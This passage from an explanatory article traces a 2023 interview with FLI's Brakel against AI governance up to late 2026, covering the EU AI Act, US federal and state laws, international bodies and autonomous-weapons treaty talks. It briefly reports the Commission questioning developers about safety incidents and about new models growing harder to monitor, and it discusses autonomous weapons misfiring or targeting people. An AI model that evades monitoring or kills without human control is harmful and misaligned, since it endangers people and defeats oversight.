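| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices (originally August 2027) |

The delays will have a lasting effect because the rules for uses such as hiring will generally cover a system already on the market only if someone substantially modifies it after the deadline, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). An employer could buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it for years before its maker had to meet the high-risk requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not they are modified.

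Brakel feared that politicians wouldn't bother to revise an AI law once they had passed it. The Commission proposed the amendments about fifteen months after the Act came into force, and they became law eight months later. They mostly gave companies more time, but they also added a new ban. Revising the law was easier than Brakel had feared, at least when companies and governments both wanted it.

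The delay did not affect the rules for general-purpose models, which mattered most to FLI. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can now demand documents, inspect models and order developers to reduce risks. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after getting these powers, it sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their additional duties.

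*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, an FLI publication, reports that in November the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor.

It is too early to tell whether the Commission will do more than ask questions. The unit in charge of using the new powers had 36 people in July, according to Stan. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups complain that the strictest duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to learn to verify those claims, and to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

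### What Brakel expected from Washington

Three days before the interview, President Biden signed a long executive order on AI. Brakel liked its breadth. It required developers to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and it dealt with housing, jobs and education. He thought this answered the debate over whether AI policy should deal with present harms or future catastrophes, because one order could address both.

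Brakel mainly complained that the order gave most of the work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and can't enforce anything. He suggested that another body, perhaps within the Department of Energy, should do the enforcing. His complaint was a little too harsh, because the order's reporting rules had legal force under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make demands of industry. The Commerce Department, which includes NIST, was in charge of those rules.

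Brakel had similar doubts about the White House's AI Bill of Rights, which was guidance for federal agencies. He thought it might help prevent something like the child benefits scandal in his native Netherlands, where an algorithm that considered people's second nationality wrongly marked parents as fraudsters. Some had to repay up to ten years of benefits at once, and some lost their children. But he thought most of the risk came from outside the federal government, where the guidance didn't apply. He said people had to look to Congress for enforceable law.

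He was right that the order was a weak foundation. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Congress didn't replace it and hadn't passed a comprehensive AI law by December 2026. The bill that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was preparing in 2023 never appeared, and he and three colleagues published a policy roadmap instead.

Brakel drew some confidence from AI policy being "remarkably bipartisan", since both parties regretted having left social media alone for so long. The Senate gave good evidence of this in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. But senators who agree that states should be free to act don't necessarily agree on a federal law, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Democrats won both houses of Congress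 in November 2026, partly because of voters' worries about AI, but any bill they pass will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

Meanwhile, the Trump administration has found its own way to control the most powerful models. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to these models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of a new model at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the order rejects any licensing requirement.

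Few people in 2023 would have expected this from a government that opposed AI regulation. It shows that the United States could stop a release without a new agency or law. But in November 2026 The Information reported that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the testing framework. Companies can't easily prepare for tests they know little about, and the public can't tell whether a model passed. This is far from the independent checks against known criteria that Brakel wanted.

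### Whether others copied Europe

Docker asked why the EU's law mattered when most of the leading companies were American. Brakel answered that officials who have to write an AI law will look at what already exists, and the Act was "the only game in town". He added that there are only so many ways to write a rule on transparency. He pointed to a Brazilian bill that copied much of the Act, and thought American states might do the same, as California had with the EU's data privacy law.

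California and New York passed their own laws while Congress didn't act. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue and far below the EU's limit.

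Illinois has gone furthest towards what Brakel wanted. He had hoped the EU's law would require audits of the most powerful models, but Illinois adopted compulsory audits first. The Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in any state.

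These three laws don't seem to draw much on the AI Act. Like the Act, they address incident reports and the risks of the largest models, but they omit its long list of banned and high-risk uses. Their published safety frameworks are based more directly on the companies' own responsible scaling policies. New York modelled much of the final version of its law on California's. Colorado's 2024 law is a better example of European influence. It put duties on the developers and users of "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring and lending, but the state postponed it before it took effect.

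Brakel's prediction was more accurate outside the United States. Brazil's Senate passed its AI bill in December 2024. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has special rules for "high-impact" uses such as hiring and health care, though its maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

American developers have to follow the EU's rules even if no state copies them. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. OpenAI and Anthropic could avoid these powers only by leaving the European market.

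## International institutions and a treaty on autonomous weapons

The EU can fine companies that offer AI in Europe, but it has no power over models built and used elsewhere. Brakel wanted global institutions as well. When Docker asked which existing organisation these should copy, he said they would need features of several. He wanted a laboratory where governments develop AI together, a body that builds scientific agreement about the risks, and some means of enforcement, though not necessarily all in the same place.

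In its summit recommendations, the Future of Life Institute had described a global agency, perhaps with associated bodies, that would identify risks, promote shared standards such as limits on dangerous capabilities, and help countries enforce them. FLI pointed to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, which proposes an international organisation that certifies countries rather than companies. Members would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, so even a reluctant government might join to keep access to their markets.

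### A CERN for AI

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets governments share equipment that few could afford alone. Brakel's international laboratory for AI would work similarly, but it wouldn't need a single site because it would have no particle accelerator to house. He liked that CERN doesn't admit every country, since a few leading countries could start quickly and let others in later. FLI was more cautious in its written recommendations and suggested a CERN only for safety research.

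Docker asked whether Brakel would welcome a Manhattan Project for AI, in which an American president promised to build it safely before any company did. Brakel joked that he would rather call it an Apollo project, because the Manhattan Project led to a bomb. He saw possible benefits if safety really came first, but he preferred a group of countries to "putting all of my eggs in the basket of one state".

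Docker pointed out that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all started with safety in mind, in response to others who might act irresponsibly. He suggested that a government could enter the race for the same reason and speed it up. Brakel answered that the government could impose a hard compute limit on private companies, so that only the carefully designed project worked at the frontier.

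That might work within one country, but the US government can't limit a Chinese laboratory, and an American state project would give China a good reason to start its own. A joint laboratory would ease the race only if the leading countries shared it or agreed to limit their other projects. Its success therefore depends on enforcement, which Brakel considered in many ways the hardest of the three functions.

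Europe has used the name for more modest plans. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, compared a €20 billion plan for very large computing centres to a CERN for AI. That November the Commission launched RAISE, a virtual institute that pools computing power, data and researchers for the use of AI in science, with an initial €107 million. These plans may help Europe compete, but they do not provide oversight of the most advanced American and Chinese models.

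### Faster agreement on the science

Many people at Bletchley were talking about an IPCC for AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. Brakel was "not too excited", given how little the world had done about climate change. He wanted a body that worked much faster and kept industry from using one or two papers, or none at all, to make the science look more disputed than it was.

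The International AI Safety Report has met the demand for speed. Bengio's group has taken little more than a year to produce each full report, with two short updates in between, while the IPCC takes five to seven years to complete a full assessment. The scientists also have the final say over the AI report's text, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summary line by line.

Brakel mentioned a new UN advisory body on AI whose members included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of FLI. In 2024 that body recommended a UN scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and the General Assembly created both in August 2025. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 over American objections, and the panel reports every year. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva in July 2026. The panel's reports are not allowed to prescribe policy, and the dialogue is a forum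 for discussion, so neither can bind governments or companies.

### Enforcement and consent

No international body can yet enforce limits on advanced AI. The UN advisory body considered an agency with such powers but didn't recommend one for the time being. The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI and human rights for signature in 2024, but it has no penalties and leaves out national defence.

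The most recent attempt, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, is voluntary. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

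Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.

Brakel wanted enforcement to begin with the countries that expose the world to the biggest risks, because he thought waiting for all 193 members of the UN would take too long. This is sensible, but it conflicts with his view that developers should get other people's approval before going ahead with a technology that carries a risk of extinction. He gave that view when Docker asked whether it was ethical to develop such a transformative technology when most people, such as Docker's own grandmother, had never formed an opinion on it. Brakel doubted that people have a general right to be consulted about inventions,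 even ones that change lives, as the wheel must have done, but he thought a risk of extinction was different. He had walked past PauseAI protesters at Bletchley and thought their anger was justified.

Brakel compared AI to nuclear weapons, which could bring a nuclear winter to people who never had a say in them. But an agreement among the leading AI powers would also exclude most of those people, at least at first. They might well prefer a treaty they didn't write to no treaty, but that wouldn't mean they consented to the technology. He admitted that consultation would always be limited.

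Governments have so far achieved neither half of his plan. The broad UN bodies have no power, and the small group that signed the Paris Call doesn't include the two countries he would have started with.

### The case against autonomous weapons

FLI had asked Britain to keep autonomous weapons off the Bletchley agenda because treaty talks were emerging elsewhere and too many topics might hold up progress on civilian AI. The EU's AI Act exempts military AI, and the UN's new panel doesn't cover it either.

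The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants new rules for autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) defines them as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention, and describes them as already a reality. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflicts, but armies haven't yet deployed them widely.

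Brakel told Docker that armies mainly want speed and scale. If one side's weapons react instantly, the other side can't wait for a person to approve each shot. Docker added that soldiers are expensive and need food and sleep, and Brakel agreed that heavy casualties can turn the public against a war. He also expected autonomy to help weaker forces. Only a large state can afford a fleet of fighter jets, but a small group can adapt drones from Amazon, and software costs almost nothing to copy.

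Brakel objected on moral grounds to letting a machine decide who lives or dies. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about these weapons, was on a hill in Afghanistan when the Taliban sent a girl of about six to scout the area. Brakel said the laws of war set no age limit for combatants, so a machine that followed them would have shot her, but Scharre felt that he couldn't. An engineer could program a machine never to shoot children, but nobody can list in advance every case where a decent soldier would hold fire.

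Soldiers also kill people out of fear, anger or exhaustion. In the United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), the Russian delegate argued that autonomous weapons can make fewer errors than human operators. If that proves true, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. Docker gave one reason for doubt when he said that machines fail in ways people don't expect. An expert had told him that a pattern painted on the side of a car can make a drone's software mistake the car for something else.

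Brakel was also concerned about responsibility for war crimes. Suppose a soldier presses a button to launch 10,000 drones, and one of them kills an enemy who has already raised his hands. The soldier neither chose that target nor knew about the surrender. The link between the person and the killing is even weaker if the weapon is a submarine that someone activated months earlier. A court could punish a commander who launched a weapon knowing that it would hit civilians, but would struggle to convict one who had good reason to trust the weapon.

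Brakel was especially worried about the Taiwan Strait. He imagined the United States and China both deploying autonomous systems there, each trained on classified data. One system might mistake a ray of sunlight for an attack and fire, the other side's systems would respond, and within seconds both countries would have lost so much that they would almost have to retaliate. Neither country could have tested its systems properly, because there is no safe way to rehearse a real battle between them.

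Sunlight caused a false alarm in September 1983, when Soviet satellites registered its reflection off clouds as American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false. An automatic response would have left him no time to make that judgement.

Brakel feared terrorist groups too, since they could send drones to kill people of a particular ethnic group.

Brakel understood why a soldier who had lost a friend in battle would want autonomous weapons. But he thought such soldiers often assumed that their own side would have the only ones, or the best ones. That assumption was reasonable for Americans fighting ISIS in Iraq, but an equal opponent would have similar weapons, and both sides would then risk a war that neither intended.

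A general could accept all of this and still want the weapons, because it would be worse to face a rival who has them without having any. AI companies have the same problem when they consider pausing alone. Brakel's reply is a good argument for a treaty that binds both rivals, but it gives neither of them much reason to hold back first.

### Weapons that target people

Brakel described two ways a treaty could limit autonomous weapons. It could require commanders to keep "meaningful human control" over their weapons, in addition to their existing duties to spare civilians and avoid disproportionate harm. Or it could focus on weapons that target people and be more lenient with those that target tanks, ships or planes.

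A tank is nearly always a military target, so a weapon that targets only tanks is less likely to break the laws of war. Soldiers are harder to tell from civilians, and a soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target. Brakel's nightmare was a swarm of drones that picks out people by their faces or other inherent characteristics, because someone could use it to commit genocide. A swarm that recognises only tanks would be far less useful for that.

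The distinction deals well with atrocities but less well with Brakel's other concerns. Tanks have crews, so a machine that attacks one would still be deciding to kill people. The distinction also does little to prevent accidental escalation in the Taiwan Strait, where the fighting would mostly be between ships, aircraft and missiles. To prevent that, a treaty would have to restrict the weapons that Brakel considered less problematic.

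Diplomats have leaned towards the other approach. A draft under discussion in Geneva in March 2026 called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to ThePrint.

### The missed deadline

Brakel saw a fairly broad consensus for some kind of limit on autonomous weapons. He recalled a UN resolution that had passed with about six votes against and more than 160 in favour. The General Assembly's disarmament committee had approved the resolution on 1 November 2023, the day before the interview, by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 22 December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions.

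The agreement was weaker than these numbers suggest, because the resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General for a report. The United States voted for it but told the committee that the time wasn't right to negotiate a binding treaty. Russia voted against it and opposed any such treaty, while China abstained, according to *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. Support has hardly changed since. In autumn 2026, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

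Brakel also mentioned a joint appeal by Guterres and the president of the ICRC. IBNS's *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that they wanted governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. By the end of that year, governments hadn't even agreed to negotiate one.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which already restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The CCW has 128 member countries and decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In September 2026 its expert group agreed on possible elements of an agreement but left open whether it would be binding. The CCW's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, was to decide the next step.

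Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiations on binding rules. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the plan shrank during the week:

| Time | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
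| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to spell out existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, but ABC News reports the same result. Russia reportedly refused to accept the word "negotiate" in any form. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names Israel as an opponent alongside Russia and the United States.

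Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement". It is a small step forward, because the expert group could previously draft only elements of an agreement, whereas governments now have until 2028 to draft the agreement itself. But they haven't said whether it will be binding, and Russia or the United States can still block it. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had set no clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. FLI's Max Tegmark complained that governments had settled for talking about the issue for a fourteenth year.

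### A treaty without the great powers

Løvold concludes that governments wanting a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. The ban on anti-personnel landmines came about that way. In 1996 the CCW agreed only on weak restrictions, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a full ban, which they signed in Ottawa the following year. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

Brakel thought a treaty on autonomous weapons would be worth having on the same terms. He argued that although the United States had not ratified the landmine ban, it used no mines outside the Korean Peninsula because so many other countries had made the ban a norm.

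That was American policy when he said it. President Trump had lifted the restrictions in 2020, and President Biden had restored them in 2022. In November 2024 Biden agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, and in December 2025 the Washington Post reported that Pete Hegseth, Trump's defence secretary, had ordered an end to Biden's restrictions. The norm influenced the United States, but without a treaty obligation each president could decide whether to respect it.

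Some members have also left the treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, announced their withdrawal in 2025 because they feared a Russian attack. The treaty has held up worst where countries expect to fight, but it has still done a great deal of good. About 160 countries remain, and members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

This is a bad sign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which armies value more than they ever valued landmines. Cheating would also be easier, because inspectors can count a stockpile of mines, but a software update could turn a remote-controlled drone into an autonomous one.

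Another reason Brakel wanted a treaty was that it would matter to countries other than the great powers. No treaty dealt specifically with autonomous weapons, though the general laws of war apply to them, so he overstated the case when he said that no regulation existed. Turkey could export the weapons freely, and he worried about the effect on North Africa. Turkey abstained in the 2023 vote and might not join a treaty, but its customers might, and a treaty that banned members from acquiring certain weapons would shrink the market for them.

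Finally, Brakel hoped that a treaty would give the United States and China ideas for private agreements about the Taiwan Strait. Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024, without such a treaty, that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement didn't cover the autonomous ships and drones that Brakel feared might start a war by accident.
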